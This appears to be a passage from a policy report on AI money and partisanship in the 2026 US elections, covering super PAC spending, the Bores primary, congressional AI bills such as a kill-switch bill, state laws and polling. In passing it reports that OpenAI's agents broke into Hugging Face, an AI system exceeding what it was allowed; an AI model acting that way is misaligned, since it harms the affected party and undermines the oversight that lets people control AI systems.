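Reports of how much the networks raised and spent differ by tens of millions of dollars. The table compares the main figures, with those for July from Citation Needed and the totals for the whole election from a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit.

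| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, as announced or reported | more than $140 million | $80 million |
| Raised by its super PACs, July 2026 | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent for or against candidates, July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Spent over the whole election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |

Leading the Future claimed $140 million in April, but that total included its affiliates, and Bloomberg describes it as money committed, which donors can still withdraw. Public First's super PACs had apparently spent more than twice what they had raised. The difference presumably came from the nonprofit, so voters can't learn from the PACs' filings whose money it was.

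Totals for the whole industry also depend on which groups a tracker includes. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million from AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. Gage uses another tracker's total of $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. That $27.9 million is about half of Bloomberg's figure for Leading the Future alone. Bloomberg may have included spending outside federal races, such as more than $2 million in ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

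All the counts agree that supporters of regulation were not short of money.

### The Bores primary

Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District seat that Jerrold Nadler was leaving. Weigel noted that Bores was not close to being the front-runner when Leading the Future began attacking him in November 2025. The attack brought him attention, and he told Weigel that the industry sounded "terrified" that he would stand up to it.

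Think Big spent more than $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him by Bloomberg's count, or roughly $12 million according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode AI. Other groups that wanted tough AI rules brought the total on his side to between $18 million and $19 million. Two factions of one industry therefore spent about $27 million on a single House primary, and Bores lost even though his side spent more than twice as much.

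On June 23, Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second in a field of five. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). He had cosponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety himself, so the district replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against a legislator who had written a state AI law, and it could point to his defeat as a warning to others. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the network did not celebrate, and he took its silence as a sign that it knew it was not responsible for the result (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The effect of the spending is uncertain because Lasher, the winner, was a strong candidate with his own supporters, and both sides' ads ran at the same time. But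 Lasher had also sponsored the law, so his win does little to warn legislators against sponsoring similar ones.

The fight also cost Leading the Future a second gift of $25 million from Brockman, who canceled it because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. Conway distanced himself from the network in October and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. A new super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, had launched in June to counter the industry's groups. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

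### The November results

Leading the Future had kept $31 million for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent only about $10 million of that, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, while the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries. Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026) reported that one batch of Leading the Future's endorsements named four Democrats and four Republicans, none in a competitive race.

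By Bloomberg's tally after the election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates had won, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a major state AI bill and will now sit in the House.

The exception to the industry's caution was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. In the last weeks, American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee linked to Leading the Future, spent to defend the Republican senator, Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their spending at $4.8 million, though other counts give about $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won.

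Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. The table lists five Republicans, with figures mostly from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Republican | Backed by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Montana House | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
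| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina House | Leading the Future (primary) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques, Alabama House | Public First (primary) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | Public First (primary) | $263,000 | Won |

Flint's loss surprised the network. Fox News had described his district as reliably Republican when the network began supporting him. The Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $612,000 against Buckhout. All five candidates it opposed lost, and so did all six opposed by another group, Tomorrow Together, according to Gage.

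### Why the win rates say little

A super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with an even chance, on average 38 of the first group and four of the second will win, for a total of 42 out of 48, even if the PAC's money changes nothing. Leading the Future's 41 wins are about what such a PAC could expect.

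Fairshake reported a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Across all crypto and AI groups, safe bets made up 61% of the contests and 18% of the dollars. Small gifts to sure winners still buy goodwill, which is probably their purpose, but those wins aren't evidence that the money moved votes.

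The year also favored Democrats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall*. The political scientist Jake Grumbach says in The New Republic's *Democratic “Moderation” Isn’t What Produced the Wave* that the parties now "rise and fall together" in such elections. If the PAC in the example had backed Republicans in all eight even races, it might have won only one in a Democratic year, while with eight Democrats it might have won seven with spending of the same quality.

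Graham's defeat is therefore weak evidence that AI money hurt her. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine, where AI groups spent much less or nothing. The advocates' perfect record is also weak evidence that their spending worked, because Republicans were easier to beat in 2026 than in most years. The Guardrails Alliance's strongest evidence is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, which a Democratic wave can't explain. The group spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

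A better measure would compare each candidate's margin with the margins of same-party candidates in similar districts without AI money. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Did the money keep both parties in play?

Both networks say they work across party lines. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it should build "a broad coalition". Carson said voters' interest in AI safety would force politicians in both parties to take a critical stance on technology by 2028.

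The super PACs' spending gives them some support. In White's count, $50.2 million of the $79 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. Much of the Democratic share came from Bores's primary, because White counts money spent against a Democrat in a primary as helping that candidate's Democratic rivals. Spending for and against Bores therefore both counts as benefiting Democrats. Without the roughly $23 million that the two networks spent on that race, the split is almost even, with about $27 million for Democrats and $29 million for Republicans.

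Public First was less balanced than its structure suggests. By July, 75% of its spending had supported Democrats and 23% had supported Republicans. But it still found Republicans willing to accept its help after Trump had called Anthropic "woke". Two of its Texas candidates, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, advanced to runoffs in May. Texas voters would have seen the name Defending Our Values, not Anthropic's. By July, every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won a primary, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

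Leading the Future's spending was also uneven between the parties. All the money it had spent opposing candidates by July targeted Democrats, and its largest general election bet was on a Republican. In September it announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including Mississippi and Louisiana, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The AI super PACs accounted for a small part of the technology industry's political money, and most of the rest went to Republicans. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. These totals overlap with the gifts to Leading the Future. Elon Musk alone gave more than $445 million. The Financial Times, quoted in Kelley's *Weekly Grounding #163*, put technology donors' total giving to Republican groups at more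 than $600 million, nearly eight times what the AI super PACs spent on both parties.

Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), citing a Politico investigation, reports that 659 Democratic campaign ads mentioned data centers in this election, up from none between 2020 and 2024, and that another 387 attacked the big technology companies. Brown used anger at data centers to win back a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa did the same to become governor of Texas. After the election, Greg Casar said the new House majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

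Similar messages came from the Republican side. In Kansas, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". An ad like that leads Republicans to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, which Gober's "MAGA warrior" ad did not do.

The networks' money reached both parties, but the messages about AI that voters were most likely to hear presented Democrats as opponents of the industry and Republicans as its allies. In John Zaller's model of public opinion, such messages sort voters. Most of the messages, however, were about data centers, jobs and billionaires, and only a few were about catastrophic risk. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, linked billionaires to catastrophic risk in his victory speech when he spoke of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning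 of extinction. If more Democrats speak that way, distrust of the industry could make concern about catastrophic risk part of the party's identity too.

Election losses may also change how Republicans act. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said the "beat China" message failed in places where the party needed it. Amy Kremer of Humans First accused Republicans of having "gambled our majorities on big AI money". Donalds, now governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after campaigning against AI super PACs and refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House disliked.

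Industry donors have a reason to turn to Democrats now that the party will run Congress. One technology executive told the Financial Times that his company would hedge its bets in the next election. Some Democrats already sound receptive. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Think Big, says a federal law should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". More industry money for Democrats like these would make the party less united on AI and could make a strict safety law harder to pass, even with both parties still divided.

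## Where members of Congress and state legislators stand

Many members of Congress had already taken sides on AI by the time donors and super PACs spent their money in 2026. Politicians split over race and abortion before voters did, so if AI is following the same course, the split should show first in what members say and which bills they sponsor. So far, most members talk about AI in general like the rest of their party, but several of the best-known bills on severe risks had sponsors from both parties.

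### What members of Congress say about AI

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, tried to sort every member of Congress by attitude to AI. She labeled each member generally critical, generally positive or mixed, based on public statements and bills. She usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored new safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve the states' power to regulate AI. She usually counted those who wanted deregulation to speed up AI as positive, including Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who had argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure.

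Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels as a result. She found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members, though her party counts add up to 255. She gave rounded shares for two of the labels, and the "mixed" row below is the remainder.

| | Republicans (118) | Democrats (134) |
|---|---|---|
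| Generally positive | nearly 70% | under 15% |
| Generally critical | under 15% | nearly 60% |
| Mixed | over 15% | over 25% |

The gap is wide, but the labels are less certain than the percentages suggest. Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". In her first version, about two-thirds of the Democrats she classified were "critical". After she sent it out, anxious Democratic press officers called to say that the label was too simple, and she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Dave Min of California, one of the Democrats first labeled "critical", had warned of "a revolution on our hands" but then sent her a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member described as very positive.

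She also had to leave out about 280 members. If all of them were mixed, only about 30% of Republicans in Congress would be positive and about 30% of Democrats critical. The parties would still differ, but most members of each would have no clear position.

The labels also combine positions on data centers, privacy, jobs and China. A senator who wanted quick permits for data centers and compulsory tests for frontier models would fit both groups. The analysis is therefore weak evidence of lawmakers' views on catastrophic risk. Mathur also published it a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

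Nobody coded members' views in the same way in earlier years, so the evidence of change over three years comes from members' memories. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who arrived in 2023, told Mathur that "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, recalled the House task force of 2024, whose 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. They are probably right about the mood, but recommendations are easier to agree on than rules with penalties, so some of the lost agreement may never have extended to binding law.

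Magaziner blames President Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back, and Vince Fong, a California Republican, told Mathur that "the president's leadership is critical". Both remarks fit the theory that members follow a party cue. Other Republicans gave reasons that have little to do with Trump or AI. Tom McClintock of California wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better," an argument that could apply to almost any industry.

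### Bills with sponsors from both parties

The table lists the main 2026 proposals with support from both parties, plus one Republican bill. Most of the details come from the sponsors and from WLRN's mid-September rundown of the bills, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

| Proposal | Sponsors or backers | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
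| CHATBOT Act | Ted Cruz (R), Brian Schatz (D) | Make AI companies offer family accounts so that parents can control children's use of chatbots | Announced in April |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems; let Homeland Security order it | Introduced in the House, July 23 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Announced in the House, September 9 |
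| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Blocked in the Senate, September 16 |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Make developers take reasonable precautions; send in government auditors; block some state laws | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| Chip export bills | Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip limits to the defense bill | Tighten limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | In talks on the annual defense bill in early December |
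| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | 21 Democrats, 8 Republicans | Not a bill: an informal group that will brief members and promote legislation | Formed November 19 |

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government more direct power than S. 2938, which provides for testing models but would not let officials stop one. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill with Lieu two days after OpenAI admitted that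 its agents were responsible for the breach.

Another Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked Kennedy's milder version. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The dispute shows that Republicans disagree about how much to ask of AI companies, though one objection doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill.

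The draft AI bill from Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) initially stalled more over disagreements with Anthropic than over party. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier AI bill together in 2023. In July 2026 the three senators were close to an agreement when the disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to …*. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

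Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that by September 10 the senators were talking of introducing the bill as early as the following week. Negotiators were also discussing whether the government should have to go through a federal court to block the release of an unsafe model. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without losing the AI race, according to Reuters. Trump suggested the same day that he would not sign new rules. Both sides wanted an agreement, but by the end of the month Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the senators did not yet have "bipartisan agreement on that bill."

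Members of both parties have opposed the administration's chip policy, which since December 2025 has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Fear of China, which makes Republicans want fewer rules in most AI bills, makes them want more rules on chips.

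The new caucus is the clearest sign that some Republicans accept the idea of catastrophic risk from AI. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the caucus's concerns, alongside misuse and national security. Its members range from Yassamin Ansari and Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, to Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat and wants it to override state laws. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) found the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Joining the caucus does not commit a member to vote a particular way. The caucus has eight Republicans, about 4% of their party in the House, and 21 Democrats, about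 10% of theirs.

The day after Trump called fears of AI a hoax on September 14, ten House members signed a letter asking their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists seven Democrats and three Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Johnson canceled that Thursday's votes, and the House left early for its election recess.

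A bill needs only one member from each party to be called bipartisan, so it helps to count members as well as bills. Not counting action on chips or children, at least 16 Republicans, about 6% of the roughly 270 in Congress, joined the caucus, signed the letter, or sponsored or negotiated a bill on severe AI risk in 2026. Democrats will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, so a small group could be enough if it agreed on one bill. But in 2026 Josh Hawley, Kennedy and Cruz were each promoting a different one.

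Few AI bills of any kind have become federal law. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one that had, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets nonconsensual intimate images and passed the House 409 to 2. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that he had not seen a serious AI bill come to the House floor.

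### State legislators and governors

State legislators from both parties have proposed frontier transparency bills, which would require developers to publish how they manage severe risks. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from around the start of 2026, counted nine, of which Democrats had proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. If the nine include the California and New York laws, both proposed by Democrats, Republicans proposed four of the seven bills in other states.

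Legislators' interest in AI safety has not sorted by party, but enactment has so far. Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York, both Democrats, signed frontier safety bills in 2025. Illinois, which also has a Democratic governor, passed one in 2026, and Saxena counts it among the states with such laws. No Republican governor appears to have signed one. The party gap may widen in 2027, because Democrats won full control of six more states in November.

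In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. It would also require developers to publish plans for protecting children, which the frontier AI laws in California and New York do not. Republicans control Utah's legislature and governor's office, so the bill didn't need Democratic votes to pass.

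Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Keith does not say why he withdrew it. Federal pressure is a plausible explanation, since the White House disliked the bill and Trump's order of December 2025 threatened states that regulate AI, but the bill may also have run out of time or lacked votes. Utah Republicans do not seem to have punished Fiefia for the bill, since they nominated him for the state Senate seat he won in November.

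Fiefia also differs from Republicans in Washington about who should regulate. He thinks states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks, which cross state lines. But he opposes the FRONTIER Act's three-year ban on some state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel in Washington on December 1. Obernolte, a fellow Republican who wrote that provision, also wants companies to report incidents. They disagree partly because they work at different levels of government. In 2025, legislators from all 50 states opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, as Inside Privacy noted.

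### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Surveys of local officials show what the parties thought about AI before their national leaders had taken clear positions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in mid-2023, after ChatGPT came out. Both groups answered the same questions, including whether the government should regulate AI.

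| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

Support grew in both parties, but much faster among Republicans, which halved the gap. Officials from the two parties expected similar things from AI, and most of them foresaw more surveillance and misinformation. Democrats were more likely to favor most of the remedies, including stronger antitrust rules, higher corporate taxes and regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair".

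That pattern probably arose because officials who already disagreed about taxes and regulation carried the disagreement over to AI, as Saunders's theory of sorting would predict. Party leaders could hardly have caused it, since neither party had a settled position on AI in 2023. Hatz and colleagues see the narrowing gap as a hopeful sign for a federal law.

That hope now looks dated, although the surveys can't be compared directly with the NOTUS analysis. Local officials answered a general question in private, and 57% of them thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress have to vote on AI, raise money from people who care about it and answer to a president who has taken a public position on it. No one appears to have repeated the survey since Trump returned to office, so it's unknown whether local Republicans kept their new support for regulation.

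### Which policies divide officials

Officials agree most readily on rules that Republicans can support for reasons of their own. These include protections for children, bans on nonconsensual intimate images, and limits on chips for China. Both parties also support research, training and voluntary standards. In July, according to Saxena, the House Science Committee approved 11 such bills from Obernolte's package, while the safety rules were still waiting for a hearing in a different committee, partly because Obernolte introduced them only on July 23.

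Legislators divide most over proposals that would stop companies from building AI or make them get permission first. The Sanders–Casar bill had no Republican sponsors. Neither did a narrower bill on managing AI risk that Mark Warner introduced in October with fellow Democrats Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Warner and Schatz both work with Republicans on other AI issues, Warner with Hawley on jobs and Schatz with Cruz on children's chatbots. They may not have looked for a Republican sponsor a month before an election, but the lack of one suggests that a senator who will cosponsor a bill on children's chatbots may not cosponsor one on severe risk.

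Members of Congress are divided over data centers and energy too, though in the NOTUS analysis they disagreed mostly about utility bills, climate and speed. Whether to override state law divides Republicans more than Democrats, because Republican governors and legislators have their own laws to protect.

Most of the Republicans who work with Democrats on severe risk support requiring at least one of tests, incident reports, shutdown controls or audits, but they disagree about how much power to give the government. Liccardo thinks disclosure and audits by outside firms could move fastest, because the large developers and the safety advocates already support them. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits without expanding the government. They could use private auditors, but they are still working out how to avoid a conflict of interest if companies choose and pay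 their own auditors.

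## Where voters stand

Voters appear to be much less divided by party on AI than members of Congress are. Similar shares of Democratic and Republican voters fear the worst outcomes from AI, and majorities of both think the government has done too little to regulate it. They differ more on how fast AI should develop, whether to pause it and how much competition with China matters.

Polls on AI are hard to compare because pollsters choose their samples and define Democrats and Republicans differently. Pew groups independents with the party they lean toward (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). The survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) evidently did much the same, since only 157 of its 1,320 respondents were counted as independents. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Politico instead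 grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, which leaves out people who didn't vote. Public First, the London firm that ran the Politico poll, is not the American super PAC network of the same name.

The pollster's interests matter too. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the survey reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, favors regulation. The University of Massachusetts Amherst poll comes from the political scientists who wrote about it, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. The table also uses Fox News; YouGov (2026); The Washington Times (2026) on the Axios Harris survey of company reputations; Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) on the AP-NORC poll; and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) on the November exit poll. Gaps are in percentage points, except the Axios Harris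 gap, which is in reputation-score points.

| Poll, dates and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 19–21, 2025 (1,228) | Require safety measures and government approval before release | 74% | 74% | 0 | Transformer |
| Same poll | Would rather ban more powerful AI than have no regulation | 47% | 48% | 1 | Transformer |
| Pew, March 24–30, 2025 (3,605) | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 | Anderson and Bishop |
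| UMass Amherst, April 2025 (national sample) | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 | Eichen and colleagues |
| Same poll | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 | Eichen and colleagues |
| Pew, June 9–15, 2025 (5,023) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Fox News, December 12–15, 2025 (1,001 registered voters) | Develop AI carefully, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Majority | Smaller majority | – | Fox News |
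| Axios Harris, published May 2026 | OpenAI's reputation score | Lower | Higher | 12 | The Washington Times |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19, 2026 (1,320) | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Politico, September 13–15, 2026 (2,064) | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 | The Blaze |
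| Same poll | At least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% | 11 | The Blaze |
| Same poll | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | 14 | The Blaze |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 (2,140) | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| CBS exit poll, November 2026 (thousands of voters) | Oppose a data center in their community | Most | Most | – | CBS News |

### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the speed

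The Politico poll is the most useful on catastrophic risk because respondents rated the chance that AI will destroy humanity on a scale with several levels. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought this was almost certain. Another 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk, and 29% and 27%, respectively, saw a moderate one. The two groups were therefore further apart than the matching 17% suggests, but most voters in both saw at least a moderate risk.

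Democrats and Republicans also want similar things from the government. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. But a person can believe human control is very important without favoring any particular law to secure it.

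Partisan gaps are larger on questions about the pace of AI development. In the same AP-NORC poll, three-quarters of Democrats and just over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Only 8% of the whole sample thought it was developing too slowly, so most of the remaining Republicans were presumably content with the current speed. Trump voters were nearly evenly divided on a pause, with 44% for it and 40% for continuing development, while Harris voters favored it by two to one.

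Competition with China probably explains part of the difference over pace. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that growing the economy and competing with countries like China were highly important, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, according to the AP story *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* in the Los Angeles Times. But slightly fewer than half of all adults rated competing with China highly important, far fewer than chose human control.

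Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the government to regulate AI when Pew asked two months after Trump returned to office. The answers probably reflect who was president as much as views about AI. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than their own country (36%). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters doubted the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that was already about as high in 2023. The total could have stayed stable even if Democrats and Republicans switched positions when the presidency changed hands.

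The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that the name of an institution can create a partisan gap. Democrats and Republicans equally supported mandatory safety measures and government approval of new models, a stricter system than Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. But 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans favored writing into law the US AI Safety Institute, whose tests were voluntary. Many people in both parties were unsure, so some of the 15-point gap may come from unfamiliarity with the Safety Institute.

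### How wide the gaps are

The first test is whether the gap between the parties is wide. The gaps on pace, a pause and regulation are well above the six points or so that chance can produce, but the gap on whether AI will almost certainly destroy humanity is zero. By this test, voters have begun to divide over AI policy, but much less over whether AI is dangerous.

Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* collects similar results from other pollsters, with partisan gaps of 11 points on where to put data centers, 12 on requiring a safety review before a company releases a new model, and 14 on fear of losing one's own job to AI. The last figure comes from Reuters/Ipsos. Penta Group advises companies on politics and has an interest in telling them that opinion has not yet hardened along party lines, but the original polls support the numbers.

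Gaps of this size are small compared with those on the most partisan issues, such as the 62-point gap Gallup found on the cause of global warming or the gap of about 40 points between strong partisans on abortion. Eichen and colleagues contrast AI with issues that define the country's partisan divides, such as gun control.

Gallup found a gap of only 20 points between the parties on climate change in 2001, close to the 22 points that now separate them on AI's pace and regulation. The comparison isn't exact, since the climate question is about a fact and the AI questions are about policy. The nearest equivalent is belief that AI is dangerous, and the parties' voters are closer together on that than Gallup's respondents were on climate in 2001. Nobody can tell from one poll whether a 20-point gap will grow, but a gap that size doesn't guarantee that an issue will stay bipartisan.

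Eichen and colleagues did not see even their 12-point gap on strict regulation as a real divide. They had expected the parties to differ, but concluded that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind", partly because majorities of both agreed. They also found that party made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Controlling for ideology is questionable here because most conservatives are Republicans, so it removes much of what sorting consists of. It would also shrink the party gap on many divisive issues. The result does fit Saunders's view of sorting, since people of the same ideology seem to have answered alike whichever party they belonged to.

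### What the repeated questions show

The second test, whether the gap is growing, depends on these repeated questions.

| Question | Earlier answers | Later answers | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | June 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | From 13 points to 1 |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026: Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | June–July 2026: Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | From 24 points to 22 |
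| Annenberg: oppose new data centers in their area | February–March 2026: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | June–July 2026: Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% | From 18 points to 15 |
| Annenberg: AI's effect on the US will be negative | February–March 2026: Democrats 45%, Republicans 38% | June–July 2026: Democrats 41%, Republicans 36% | From 7 points to 5 |
| Axios Harris: OpenAI's reputation score | 2024: about level | 2026: 12 points higher among Republicans | From 1 point to 12 |

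The parties' levels of concern about AI converged in Pew's surveys because they were moving in opposite directions, though Pew's headline presented the result as a growing consensus. Republicans had been the more worried party since at least 2021. Between 2023 and 2025, their concern fell by nine points while Democrats' rose by five. If both trends had continued, Democrats would by now be clearly the more worried party. Pew asked about AI in daily life, which covers chatbots and job applications more than loss of control, so the result is weak evidence of how voters see catastrophic risk.

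The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence for 2026 because they asked mostly the same people the same questions. The partisan gap on regulation did not widen between winter and summer, though the samples were too small to reliably detect a change of less than roughly ten points. Republicans moved 15 points against data centers in about four months, while their president was promoting the industry. Democrats moved 12 points the same way, so the parties stayed about as far apart as before.

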